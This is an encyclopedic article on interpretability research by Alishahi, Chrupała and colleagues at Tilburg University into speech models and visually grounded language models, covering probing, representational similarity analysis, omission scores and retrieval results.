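# Interpretability of spoken-language and visually grounded neural models at Tilburg University

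## Speech models, image-trained models and the research group in Tilburg

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. Most of this research concerns networks that process text. Since the mid-2010s, researchers led by Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała at Tilburg University in the Netherlands have studied networks that process recorded speech and networks that learn language by matching sentences with pictures. They want to know what these networks represent about speech sounds, words and grammar. They also study whether methods built for text models give reliable results when the input is sound.

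Some of the networks do automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns speech into text, and learn from transcribed recordings. Others train without text. A visually grounded speech model learns to match spoken descriptions with the images they describe. Chrupała (2021), in *Visually grounded models of spoken language*, traces the idea to how children learn language from indirect and noisy clues, many of them visual. A self-supervised speech model learns from unlabelled audio alone, by predicting parts hidden during training.

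### How speech differs from text

A text model receives its input already divided into units. Software splits "a dog runs on the beach" into six words or a few word pieces, each with an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and every "dog" enters the network as the same symbol. A recording of the sentence is a list of air pressure measurements. Speech models usually work with 16,000 of these samples per second, so a two-second recording of this 23-character sentence contains 32,000 numbers.

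Nothing in the 32,000 numbers marks where a word or a sound begins. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) describe speech as a sequence of continuous values with no predefined set of units and no known boundaries between them. Linguists divide speech into phonemes, sounds that distinguish words in a language, such as /b/ and /p/ in English. Phonemes have no fixed acoustic form, because the signal changes with the speaker's voice and accent, the microphone and the neighbouring sounds. In *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech*, Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała (2017) describe a 1967 experiment with the syllables /di/ and /du/. Listeners easily told the two /d/ sounds apart in isolation, but heard the same /d/ when the whole syllables were played.

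Conversely, a tiny acoustic difference can change the phoneme. In another 1967 experiment, listeners heard syllables that varied only in the delay before the vocal cords start to vibrate. They reported /ba/ when the delay was below 25 milliseconds and /pa/ when it was above, with no ambiguous range between. At 16,000 samples per second, 25 milliseconds is 400 samples. Someone analysing a text model can look up every occurrence of "dog", but someone analysing a speech model must first decide what counts as an occurrence and which stretch of numbers belongs to it.

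### From waveform to activations

The Tilburg group's first speech networks take in mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which a program computes from the raw samples. The program slides a short window along the recording, typically 25 milliseconds wide and moving 10 milliseconds at a time. In each window it measures the sound's energy at different frequencies, groups the frequencies into bands on the mel scale, and takes the logarithm of the energy in each band. The mel scale approximates human hearing by using narrow bands for low pitches and wide ones for high pitches. A cosine transform then compresses the band energies into a short list of numbers, the MFCCs. They describe the broad shape of the spectrum, which depends heavily on the position of the speaker's tongue and lips. With 13 coefficients per window, the two-second sentence shrinks from 32,000 numbers to about 2,600.

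The network that Alishahi and colleagues analysed takes these lists of 13 numbers as input. Its first layer is convolutional, which means it applies the same small filters all along the sequence. Each filter covers six windows and moves forward three at a time, which leaves about 65 positions for the sentence. Five further layers each produce a list of 512 numbers at every position, called an activation vector or representation. Nearly all the group's analyses use these vectors.

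Later models drop the hand-designed features. Wav2vec 2.0, which Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) built at Facebook, uses seven convolutional layers to process the waveform directly and shorten it by a factor of 320. Each resulting position, or frame, covers 25 milliseconds of audio and starts about 20 milliseconds after the previous one. The sentence about the dog becomes 99 frames, though it has only six words and about fifteen phonemes. The layers above treat frames the way a text model treats words or word pieces, but a frame is usually shorter than a phoneme, and a single vowel can fill half a dozen frames.

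### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network processes the positions in order, combining each new input with a vector carried over from the previous step. Information from early in the sentence can therefore affect the end only if it persists through many updates. The 2017 network is recurrent. After its last recurrent layer, it takes a weighted average over all positions to produce one vector for the whole utterance. Training moves that vector close to the vector of the matching picture and away from those of other pictures.

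A transformer processes all positions in parallel. In each layer, every position receives a weighted mix of information from the other positions, with weights that the network computes separately for each input. Interpretability researchers call this context mixing. It complicates claims about a single frame because, after a few layers, the vector at frame 40 may carry information from frame 5 or frame 90 as well as from its own 25 milliseconds of sound.

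### wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper

Three transformer models turn up again and again in this work. wav2vec 2.0 trains by a matching task. The procedure hides about half of the frames, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds, before they reach the transformer. A separate component assigns each original frame a unit from a learned inventory, which it builds by combining entries from two lists of 320. For a hidden frame $t$, the transformer's output $c_t$ should be closer to the true unit $q_t$ than to 100 distractors:

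$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/0.1)}{\sum_{\tilde q} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde q)/0.1)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and the sum runs over the true unit and the distractors. The distractors come from other hidden frames of the same utterance, so the speaker's voice alone does little to distinguish them from the true unit.

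Baevski and colleagues turned the trained network into a speech recogniser by adding one layer that outputs a character, or a blank, at every frame, and continuing training on transcribed speech. A rule then merges repeated characters and deletes the blanks. With 53,000 hours of unlabelled audio, ten minutes of transcribed speech and a separate language model to help choose the words, the system reached a word error rate of 4.8 percent on the clean test recordings of LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks.

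HuBERT keeps almost the same architecture but changes the training target. Before training, Hsu and colleagues sorted the frames into 100 clusters by the similarity of their MFCCs, and the network learned to predict the cluster labels of hidden frames. They then clustered the activations of that first network's sixth transformer layer into 500 groups and trained again on the new labels. The clusters need not match real phonemes, because a network can learn the order in which crude labels occur as long as similar sounds consistently get the same label.

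OpenAI's Whisper uses transcriptions from the start of training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, paired with transcripts of uneven quality. Its input is a log-mel spectrogram, made up of the 80 band energies from which MFCCs can be computed. wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT are encoder-only models that turn audio into one vector per frame, and the recogniser predicts characters from those vectors. Whisper is an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder also produces frame vectors, but a second transformer, the decoder, generates the text piece by piece from those vectors and the text it has already produced.

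That difference matters for anyone looking for grammar inside a speech model. When two words sound identical but are spelled differently, a recogniser has to use the surrounding words to choose the right spelling. In an encoder-only recogniser without an added language model, the encoder has to make that choice. In Whisper the decoder can make it, so an analyst who examines only the encoder may find no grammatical information there.

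| Network | Input | Spacing of positions | Layers and vector length | Training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech and image network of Alishahi and colleagues | 13 MFCCs per window | 3 windows | 5 recurrent, 512 | Match spoken captions with images |
| wav2vec 2.0 (base) | Waveform | 20 ms | 12 transformer, 768 | Identify hidden units among distractors |
| HuBERT (base) | Waveform | 20 ms | 12 transformer, 768 | Predict cluster labels of hidden frames |
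| Whisper (small) | 80-band log-mel spectrogram | 20 ms | 12 encoder and 12 decoder, 768 | Produce the transcription or a translation |

These models are old by the standards of the field. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026), the group's latest study, still uses wav2vec 2.0 and describes its chosen models as "classic" transformers that earlier probing studies have used extensively. This makes results comparable across studies but leaves open how far the results apply to larger and newer systems.

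### Forced alignment, decoding probes and RSA

To test whether a network represents phonemes, a researcher needs to know which phoneme each frame belongs to. Forced alignment provides this information by using a speech recogniser to find the start and end times at which the sounds in a transcription best fit the recording. For "dog" it might put /d/ at 0.22 to 0.28 seconds, the vowel at 0.28 to 0.42 and /g/ at 0.42 to 0.48. With a frame every 20 milliseconds, the vowel spans seven frames. Alishahi and colleagues used a toolkit called Gentle for forced alignment and discarded the few utterances it failed to align.

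The procedure places sharp boundaries in a signal whose sounds overlap, as the /di/ and /du/ example shows, and any error in the boundaries becomes an error in the labels. Text research does not have this problem. Shen and colleagues try to rely less on text by analysing single frames, where other studies average all the frames of a word. Their word labels still come from forced alignment, so this reduces the dependence on text but does not remove it.

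The most common way to analyse labelled frames is with a decoding probe, also called a diagnostic classifier, which is a simple model that learns to predict a property from a network's activations. Suppose a network produced two numbers per frame, and frames of /b/ tended to lie near (1, 3) while frames of /p/ lay near (3, 1). A probe could learn the rule "if the first number is larger, answer /p/". If the rule also works on recordings that weren't used to train the probe, the activations contain information that separates the two sounds.

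A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, report the share of errors that a probe removes relative to always answering with the most frequent phoneme. In the 2017 data, that constant answer is wrong 89 percent of the time, so a probe with 40 percent errors would remove 55 percent of them. Even a very good score shows only that the information is available in the activations, not that the network uses it.

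Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which came from neuroscience, compares two spaces without predicting labels. Take three recorded words, "cat", "cap" and "dog". For their phoneme strings $a$ and $b$, Chrupała and colleagues define similarity as

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Levenshtein}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

where the Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. "Cat" and "cap" differ in one phoneme out of three and score 0.67; each of them shares nothing with "dog" and scores 0. Now average each word's activations over time and compute the cosine similarity for the same three pairs. If the results were 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, they would correlate with the string similarities at 0.99, and one would say that the activation space is organised much like the phoneme space. Three pairs prove nothing, of course,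 and real studies use very many.

In its basic form, RSA has no trainable parts, so it cannot succeed by learning the task itself, which is a common concern with probes. But it can miss phoneme information that a probe would find. This can happen when a network stores phonemes in a few of its 512 numbers and the others, which vary for unrelated reasons, dominate the overall similarity.

### The people and their aims

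Alishahi and Chrupała came to this work from the study of language learning. Alishahi, now a professor at Tilburg University, lists computational models of human language acquisition as her primary interest on her university page. She argues that such models can spell out mechanisms that linguistic and psychological theories often describe only at a high level. In a 2017 paper with Marie Barking, the two wrote that knowing how artificial and biological networks resemble each other, and how they differ, is valuable for cognitive science as a whole. The paper won the best paper award at CoNLL, a conference on computational language learning. Its comparison with children is limited because the network was trained on captions read out by a speech synthesiser, which had almost none of the variation between speakers that an infant has to cope with.

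Researchers have since added practical aims to the cognitive one. Shen and colleagues mention privacy, because someone who deploys a speech model may need to know whether its activations reveal who is talking. InDeep's *Interpretability Techniques for Speech Models*, a 2025 tutorial at the speech conference Interspeech, was meant to help people "better understand, evaluate, debug, and optimize speech models".

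Ákos Kádár, Lieke Gelderloos and Bertrand Higy were frequent co-authors in the earlier years. Two doctoral researchers, Hosein Mohebbi and Gaofei Shen, have done much of the recent speech work. Mohebbi studies how information flows inside networks for written and spoken language, and Shen works on ways to analyse and control speech models. Tom Lentz, a phonologist formerly in Amsterdam, now works at Tilburg University. Martijn Bentum of Radboud University in Nijmegen has also worked as a postdoc for both Radboud and Tilburg, on a project that probes speech recognisers with ideas from linguistics and psycholinguistics. According to InDeep's *PhD Students*, Alishahi co-supervises Charlotte Pouw in Amsterdam, and Chrupała co-supervised Gabriele Sarti in Groningen, who received his doctorate in December 2025.

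The InDeep consortium (Interpreting Deep Learning Models for Text and Sound) links these cities. The Dutch research council NWO gave it 2 million euros. Willem Zuidema of the University of Amsterdam leads the project. The other academic partners are Tilburg, Groningen, Radboud University and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, and companies such as the telecoms firm KPN and the music service Chordify also take part. According to Radboud University, the core of the project is finding out which kinds of application need which analysis techniques, for example when adapting speech recognition to non-standard accents and dialects. The original plan ran from mid-2021 to mid-2026, but Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam gives August 2027 as the end date.

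The group has also helped to build a wider research community. Alishahi and Chrupała were among the organisers of the first BlackboxNLP in 2018, a workshop on analysing neural networks for language, and Chrupała helped to run the next two editions. Mohebbi and Sarti were among the organisers of the ninth, BlackboxNLP (2026). The workshop focuses mainly on text. The Interspeech tutorial, which eight researchers from Tilburg, Amsterdam and Nijmegen organised in Rotterdam on 17 August 2025, introduced interpretability for speech models. One half covered what activations represent, and the other covered context mixing and feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. The organisers thought speech technology had lagged behind computer vision and text processing in interpretability, and Chrupała gave the opening talk on what makes speech data difficult.

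## Language models that learn from pictures and written or phonemic captions

Before the Tilburg group trained networks on speech, it worked with written captions. *Learning language through pictures* (Chrupała, Kádár and Alishahi, 2015) introduced Imaginet, a network that reads a caption word by word and learns to predict features of the matching photograph. In 2016 the group replaced the words with phoneme symbols. Both networks are small and long outdated, but the group developed several of its analysis methods on them.

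### Imaginet

The training data come from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with about five written captions each. An existing image classifier turns each photograph into a vector of 4,096 numbers, and Imaginet learns to predict that vector from the caption.

Each word first selects its embedding, a vector of 1,024 numbers that training adjusts. The embedding then enters two recurrent networks, or pathways. The textual pathway predicts the next word at every position. The visual pathway reads the whole caption and converts its last activation vector into a predicted image vector. Both pathways use gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update the activation vector $h_t$ by mixing the old vector with a candidate $\tilde h_t$ computed from the current word and the previous vector:

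$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. Each entry of $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old value to replace. Where an entry stays near 0, the network can keep information from the first word until the end of the caption.

Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{text}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{image}}$$

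The first term is large when the textual pathway gives the correct next word a low probability, and the second grows with the gap between the predicted and the actual image vector. The group set $\alpha$ to 0.1. With $\alpha = 0$ only the visual pathway learns, and with $\alpha = 1$ the network becomes an ordinary language model. Because the pathways share their embeddings, learning to predict image vectors also changes the word vectors that the textual pathway receives.

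Training on both the picture task and the text task gave better word embeddings than training on either alone. On a benchmark of 3,000 word pairs that people had rated for similarity, similarities between Imaginet's embeddings correlated with the ratings at 0.63, compared with 0.57 for the picture task alone and 0.53 for the text task alone. Predicting words helped with pairs such as "insect" and "lizard", which are related in meaning but look different.

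The group also shuffled the words of captions and checked whether the right photograph still ranked among the top five of 5,000. Accuracy dropped substantially, even for a network trained only on the picture task. Given "a brown teddy bear laying on top of a dry grass covered ground", Imaginet retrieved photographs of teddy bears, but it retrieved photographs of real bears when the words were shuffled.

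Shuffling is a crude test of grammar, however. In one shuffled caption, the full stop landed in the middle and the network ignored everything after it. A network trained only on ordered captions may also fail on shuffled ones simply because they are unfamiliar. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) reports a related test, which fitted regressions between the activations of separately trained large language and vision models. Shuffling the captions made it much harder to predict the language activations from the image but did not significantly hurt prediction in the other direction, so the words alone may be nearly enough to predict image features.

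### Omission scores

To measure the contribution of single words, Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017), in *Representation of Linguistic Form and Function in Recurrent Neural Networks*, deleted them one at a time. The omission score of word $i$ in sentence $S$ is

$$\mathrm{omission}(i, S) = 1 - \mathrm{cosine}\big(h_{\text{end}}(S),\, h_{\text{end}}(S_{\setminus i})\big)$$

where $h_{\text{end}}$ is the activation vector at the end of the sentence and $S_{\setminus i}$ is the sentence without the word.

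Suppose the vector had only two numbers and "the black dog is running" produced (3, 4). If deleting "the" also gave (3, 4), the cosine would be 1 and "the" would score 0. If deleting "black" gave (4, 3), the cosine would be 24/25 and the score 0.04. If deleting "dog" gave (5, 0), the cosine would be 15/25 and the score 0.4. The score depends only on the vectors' directions, so a change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) would also score 0.

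One of the real captions was "a baby sits on a bed laughing with a laptop computer open". In the visual pathway, "baby" and "bed" scored high, "laptop" scored slightly above the remaining words, and those scored low. The full caption retrieved a photograph of a baby on a bed with a laptop. Without "baby", the best match was a photograph of a man lying on a bed. In the textual pathway, the scores were spread more evenly over the caption.

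Kádár and colleagues computed scores for the captions of 5,000 photographs outside the training set, and used a parser to label each word's part of speech and grammatical function. In the visual pathway, nouns scored highest, followed by adjectives and then verbs, while most function words scored low. The textual pathway responded to the loss of almost any kind of word. Compared with the textual pathway, the visual pathway was more sensitive to nouns, adjectives, numerals and participles, and less sensitive to determiners, pronouns, prepositions and finite verbs. Among grammatical functions, it was more sensitive to subjects, direct objects and adjectival modifiers, and less sensitive to determiners, auxiliaries and prepositional links.

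The low scores for verbs surprised Kádár and colleagues, who had expected picture prediction to require all content words. They concluded that the task is poorly suited to learning verbs. In *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is because a single image cannot teach a word like "open", which describes a change from one state to another. They trained a network on images from before and after an action. Also training it to predict one image from the other image and a description of the action improved its learning of verbs more than nouns, especially verbs such as "slice" that describe a result. For new combinations of familiar verbs and objects, the average surprisal of the verb (the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability) fell from 8.53 to 8.05 bits. The comparison network received both images but did not have the prediction task, so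 the gain came from that task.

Kádár and colleagues then tested whether a word's score depends only on which word it is. They fitted linear regressions to the scores of 100,000 words and measured how much of the variance the regressions explained in the remaining 160,000 or so. For comparison, they included a separate language model and a network called Sum, which predicts the image from the sum of the word embeddings and so cannot use word order.

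| Network | Word | Word and position | Word and grammatical function | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual pathway | 0.490 | 0.506 | 0.515 | 0.523 |
| Textual pathway | 0.364 | 0.703 | 0.451 | 0.715 |
| Separate language model | 0.358 | 0.586 | 0.415 | 0.601 |
| Sum | 0.654 | 0.661 | 0.670 | 0.670 |

Position matters most in the textual pathway, where it nearly doubles the explained variance. Words near the end score higher there, as expected of a network that has to predict the next word. In the visual pathway, the first words of a caption and, to some extent, the last word score higher. Captions usually begin with the main objects, as in "two zebras are grazing in tall grass on a savannah".

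For the visual pathway, grammatical function explains slightly more than position, which Kádár and colleagues take as a hint that the network is sensitive to syntax beyond word order. The effect is small. Adding grammatical function to a regression that already includes word and position raises the explained variance by 0.017 for the visual pathway and by 0.009 for Sum, which cannot be sensitive to syntax. Kádár and colleagues attribute Sum's gain to words missing from the data used to fit the regression, but such words could also account for part of the visual pathway's gain.

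Individual words show the effect more clearly. "Baby", "dog" and "laptop" have high scores as the subject of a caption and low scores as the second half of a conjunction, as in "a cow and its baby eating grass". Kádár and colleagues chose these words because grammatical function improved the prediction most for them, so they are not typical. In a preprint with the same title, Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016) add that most nouns they examined score low as modifiers, like "clock" in "clock tower". "Water" is an exception, probably because it changes what the picture shows, as in "water skiing". The parser had often mislabelled "zebra" as a modifier when it was the subject, which made it look like another exception.

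### What deleting a word cannot show

In the caption about the baby, "laptop" stands next to "computer". If one word is removed, the other still indicates the object, so the modest score of "laptop" does not necessarily mean that the laptop contributes little to the predicted picture. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes a simple network whose output stays the same as long as at least one of two inputs is on. When both are on, deleting just one does not change the output, so each scores zero, even though deleting both would change it.

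*TempShap* (2026) measures the problem in a forecasting task. Two inputs were equally noisy copies of one signal, and deleting them one at a time credited the pair with only about half of its joint value. Deleting combinations of inputs as well remedies this, but it requires many more runs of the network. For the 12-word caption, omission scores take 13 runs, while covering every combination would take 4,096. Even deleting inputs one at a time becomes impractical for large language models with long inputs, and *AttriBoT* (2024) focuses on approximating that procedure.

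Deleting a word can also make the caption ungrammatical. Removing "dog" leaves "the black is running", while the caption is still good English without "black". Nouns could therefore score high partly because deleting them produces odd input, rather than because of the missing meaning. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) describes a hypothetical classifier that labels every ungrammatical sentence as negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" as positive, but deleting almost any word changes the label to negative, whether or not the word expresses an opinion.

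Harbecke and Alt's alternative to deleting a word is to replace it with likely substitutes from a language model and average the results. On three text classification tasks, the resulting scores correlated with deletion scores at 0.60, 0.52 and 0.25. The lowest correlation was for judging whether sentences are grammatical, where one would expect deletion to do the most damage. Nobody has reported the same comparison for Imaginet, so it is unclear how much of the gap between nouns and adjectives would remain if words were replaced instead of deleted.

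Finally, an omission score measures only how far the sentence vector moves when a word is removed, so it doesn't distinguish words that help the network from words that mislead it. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, developed a similar method for text models but measured the effect on the model's decision, which let them find words whose removal improves it. Later perturbation methods for audio have all these problems and also require a choice of where to cut the audio.

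### From phoneme strings to pictures

Imaginet receives its words already separated, unlike a child. In *From phonemes to images*, Gelderloos and Chrupała (2016) therefore used a speech synthesiser's pronunciation rules to convert the MS-COCO captions into phoneme symbols, then deleted stress marks, pauses and word boundaries. "A young woman riding a horse" became one unbroken string of phonemes, from which the network had to predict the image vector.

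The network reads one phoneme at a time and passes it through three GRU layers of 1,024 units each. Each layer adds its input to its output, which made training faster. The network predicts the image vector from the top layer's last activation vector. It has no textual pathway, so everything it learns about words comes from the pictures.

With 5,000 test photographs, the phoneme network ranked the right one in the top five for 18.0 percent of captions, where guessing would give 0.1 percent. A GRU network that received whole words reached 20.5 percent, and a network that only summed word embeddings, ignoring word order, reached 15.8 percent. The phoneme network's results varied more between random starting weights than those of the word networks, and Gelderloos and Chrupała analysed only its best version.

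They ran four tests on each layer:

| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for word endings | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Correlation with phoneme edit distance | −0.30 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| Correlation with human similarity ratings | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Average position of shared phonemes, counted from the end | 12.1 | 14.9 | 16.8 |

The first test is a probe that tries to decode from each layer whether a phoneme is the last in its word. All three layers beat the 0.71 accuracy of always answering "no", so each contains some information about word boundaries, and the first contains the most. But a classifier given only the current and previous phonemes, with no input from the network, reached 0.87, and one given four phonemes reached 0.95. The network had therefore kept less boundary information than a short stretch of its own input contains. That makes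 sense for a network trained to predict pictures, but it gives little support to the idea that the network had discovered words.

Goriely and Buttery (2025), in *BabyLM's First Words*, ran a stricter version of this test on networks trained to predict the next phoneme of speech directed at or produced around children, in 31 languages. They tested the probe on words it had not been trained on and compared each network with an untrained one, a baseline that Gelderloos and Chrupała did not have. The trained networks did significantly better in every language. The untrained ones also scored above 50 percent, the chance level expected with balanced data, so a probe can pick up some boundary information even from an untrained network.

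For the next two tests they fed the network single words and compared the activations of word pairs, much as RSA does. Words that differed in more phonemes had less similar activations, and this effect was strongest in layer 1. Agreement with human ratings of meaning was strongest in layer 3, where it rose to 0.45 for words that were frequent in the captions. The top layer still reflected form to some extent, since its similarities correlate with edit distance at −0.15, compared with −0.08 for the human ratings.

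The last test paired each caption with the one whose final activation vector was most similar and located the phonemes they shared. For "A metallic bench on a path in the park", the nearest caption in layer 1 was "A man riding a bicycle on a path in a park", which has almost the same ending. In layer 3 it was one about a stone park bench. On average, the shared phonemes were further from the end of the caption in higher layers, which suggests that those layers keep information for longer.

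Chrupała later credited this study with introducing many of the analyses that researchers went on to apply to speech. They reused its probes and similarity comparisons and, like the study, asked at which layers a network shifts from encoding form to encoding meaning. The 2016 network received phonemes as symbols that were the same for every speaker. When the group switched to a model that takes audio as input, it also had to find out whether the network represents phonemes at all.

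## A network that matches spoken captions to pictures

In *Representations of language in a model of visually grounded speech signal*, Chrupała, Gelderloos and Alishahi (2017) replaced the phoneme symbols with sound. They trained a network on photographs and spoken captions, without transcriptions or word boundaries. One half of the network turns a caption into a vector, and the other half turns a photograph into a vector of the same length. Alishahi and colleagues later looked for phonemes in this network, and later grounded models from Tilburg and Nijmegen keep most of its design.

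### From sound to one vector

For synthetic speech, the caption half of the network takes 13 values per window, and its convolutional layer reads six windows at a time in steps of three, as described earlier. For human recordings, Chrupała and colleagues added the rates at which these values change and set the convolutional layer to move in steps of two.

The layers above it are recurrent highway layers, a generalisation of the GRUs in Imaginet. A GRU updates its activation vector once per position, while a recurrent highway layer updates it several times, mixing old and new values each time as a GRU does. The speech networks use two of these updates, called microsteps, in each layer. The first combines the new input with the vector from the previous position, and the second reworks the result without new input. The network for human speech has four layers of 1,024 numbers, and the one for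 synthetic speech has five layers of 512. Each layer adds its input to its output, as in the phoneme network of 2016.

That earlier network predicted the picture from the last activation vector alone, whereas the speech network takes a weighted sum over all positions. From the top layer's vectors $x_t$ it computes

$$a_t = \frac{\exp(U \tanh(W x_t))}{\sum_{t'} \exp(U \tanh(W x_{t'}))}, \qquad e = \sum_t a_t x_t$$

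where training sets $U$ and $W$. If a caption had three positions and $U \tanh(W x_t)$ came to 0, 0 and 2, the weights would be about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. An informative word near the beginning can therefore contribute directly to the result. The network then divides $e$ by its length, so that only its direction counts. The outcome is the utterance embedding, one vector for the whole caption.

The picture half is much simpler. As in Imaginet, an existing image classifier supplies 4,096 numbers per picture. A linear projection converts them to a vector with the same number of dimensions as the utterance embedding, and the network scales this vector to length 1 too. In this half, training on the captions changes only the projection. The network receives no text, but the image features already help to name objects because the classifier was trained on human labels.

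### The margin loss

Imaginet learned to reproduce a picture's features. The speech network only has to place each caption closer to its own picture than to other pictures, and each picture closer to its own caption than to other captions. For matching pairs of an utterance $u$ and an image $i$, the loss is

$$\sum_{u,i} \Big( \sum_{u'} \max[0,\, m + d(u,i) - d(u',i)] + \sum_{i'} \max[0,\, m + d(u,i) - d(u,i')] \Big)$$

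where $d$ is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity), $u'$ and $i'$ are utterances and images that do not belong to the pair, and $m$ is the margin by which the wrong ones should be further away.

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. The caption "A dog runs on the beach" produces (0.6, 0.8) and its photograph produces (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.96, so their distance is 0.04. A photograph of a kitchen produces (1, 0), at a distance of 0.4 from the caption. With a margin of 0.2, which Chrupała (2018) used with the same loss in *Symbolic inductive bias for visually grounded learning of spoken language*, the loss term for the kitchen is max[0, 0.2 + 0.04 − 0.4] = 0, so this mismatched pair leaves the network unchanged.

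A photograph of a dog in the snow might produce (0.96, 0.28), at a distance of only 0.2 from the caption. Its term in the loss is 0.2 + 0.04 − 0.2 = 0.04, so training will pull the matching pair together and push the caption and the snow picture apart. The network therefore lowers its loss by representing whatever separates the beach from the snow. Representing a word that never helps to choose between pictures does not lower the loss, however much that word matters to the grammar of the sentence.

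### Speech against text

Chrupała and colleagues trained the network on two datasets. Flickr8K contains 8,000 photographs with five captions each, which 183 crowd workers read aloud, producing about 46 hours of speech. For MS-COCO, they generated speech from the written captions with Google's text-to-speech service. They called this dataset Synthetically Spoken COCO. It contains 616,767 captions for 123,287 photographs, or 601 hours of speech in a single voice.

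Chrupała and colleagues also trained text versions for comparison. These replace the convolutional layer with a table of word embeddings, have one recurrent layer and use its last vector as the embedding. They measured performance by recall at N, the share of captions for which the right photograph is among the N closest. For testing, they held out 1,000 photographs from Flickr8K and 5,000 from COCO.

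| Data | Version | Recall at 1 | Recall at 5 | Recall at 10 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K | Speech | 0.055 | 0.163 | 0.253 | 48 |
| Flickr8K | Text | 0.127 | 0.364 | 0.494 | 11 |
| Synthetically Spoken COCO | Speech | 0.111 | 0.310 | 0.444 | 13 |
| MS-COCO | Text | 0.169 | 0.421 | 0.565 | 8 |

An earlier convolutional network by David Harwath and James Glass had reached a recall at 10 of 0.179 on the Flickr8K recordings. On COCO, the speech network's recall at 5 was 0.310, compared with 0.180 for the phoneme network of 2016. Most of this gain probably came from the new loss and other changes in the set-up rather than from the switch from phonemes to sound, because the group's word-based networks improved just as sharply between the two studies, from 0.205 to 0.421.

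The speech version finds the right photograph about half as often as the text version on Flickr8K, and almost four fifths as often on COCO. Chrupała and colleagues attribute the smaller gap on COCO to its larger size and its cleaner, more uniform speech. Both changed at once, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Flickr8K's size did not prevent better results, though. Merkx, Scholten and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling word learning and recognition using visually grounded speech*, reached 0.468 with the same recordings, a newer image classifier and recurrent layers that process the caption in both directions.

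Chrupała and colleagues examined the hundred COCO captions on which the speech version most outperformed the text version. Many contained spelling mistakes. For "a yellow and white birtd is in flight", the text version returned an irrelevant photograph, while the speech version ranked the right one first. A word-based network has no useful embedding for "birtd", but the synthesised pronunciation still resembles "bird". The hundred captions also contained more rare words, with 28 different words that occurred fewer than five times in the training data, compared with 16 in the hundred captions where text had the largest advantage.

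The other pattern involved caption length. For one 36-word caption, the text version ranked the matching photograph 470th, while the speech version ranked it second. Chrupała and colleagues suspect that the weighted sum helps the speech version pick out the important fragments of long captions. That would be an advantage of the weighted sum rather than of speech, although they also tried it in the text version and found no overall benefit.

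### Form and meaning across the layers

Chrupała and colleagues ran four tests on each layer's time-averaged activations to study how the network turns sound into an embedding, which retrieval scores do not show. They ran the same tests on the utterance embedding and on averaged MFCCs. The MFCC results indicate how much information is available before the network processes the sound.

The first test used a linear regression to predict the length of an utterance. Layer 2 gave the best predictions on the synthetic captions, while layers 3 and 4 did best on the human recordings. Some layers predicted length better than the number of time steps did, because people speak at different speeds. This suggests that the activations reflect how much someone says as well as how long it takes. The synthetic data provide weaker evidence, because the averaged MFCCs already explained much of the variance.

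In the second test, a classifier received the vector for a caption and the averaged MFCCs of a single synthesised word, and predicted whether the caption contained that word. Each caption was paired with one word it contained and one it did not, so guessing would score 0.5. The best accuracy was 0.79 on synthetic speech, in layer 4, and 0.65 on human speech, in layer 3. The need to compare a synthetic word with a real speaker's voice may have lowered the score on human speech. In his survey, Chrupała later called this test "rather simplistic" because it ignores what the words mean.

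The third test compared the network with human judgments. The SICK dataset contains pairs of image and video descriptions that people rated for how related their meanings are. Chrupała and colleagues synthesised the sentences, fed them to the COCO network and computed the cosine similarity of each pair in every layer. They then applied RSA to the sentences by correlating these similarities with the human ratings, with the similarities in the text version, and with how closely the spelling of the two sentences matched.

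The correlation with spelling rose in the lower layers and then fell, while the correlation with human ratings rose until layer 4 and fell in layer 5. Chrupała and colleagues had not expected the late drop, and suspected that the top layer was too specialised in COCO captions. On COCO's own captions, the correlation with the text version kept rising up to the top layer, which supports this explanation. The speech network's correlation with human ratings was much lower than the text version's. SICK has no human recordings, but *Semantic sentence similarity* (2021) later provided rated sentence pairs in both synthetic and natural speech.

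The last test used 34 pairs of words that sound the same but differ in spelling and meaning, such as "pairs" and "pears". A synthesiser pronounces both words the same way, so a classifier can only tell them apart by context. For each pair, Chrupała and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which word a caption contained, and measured how many errors it removed compared with always choosing the more frequent word. The task generally became easier with each successive layer. The classifiers separated "sale" from "sail" and "pairs" from "pears" very well. They failed on "peaking" and "peeking", but almost every "peaking" in the captions was a misspelling of "peeking".

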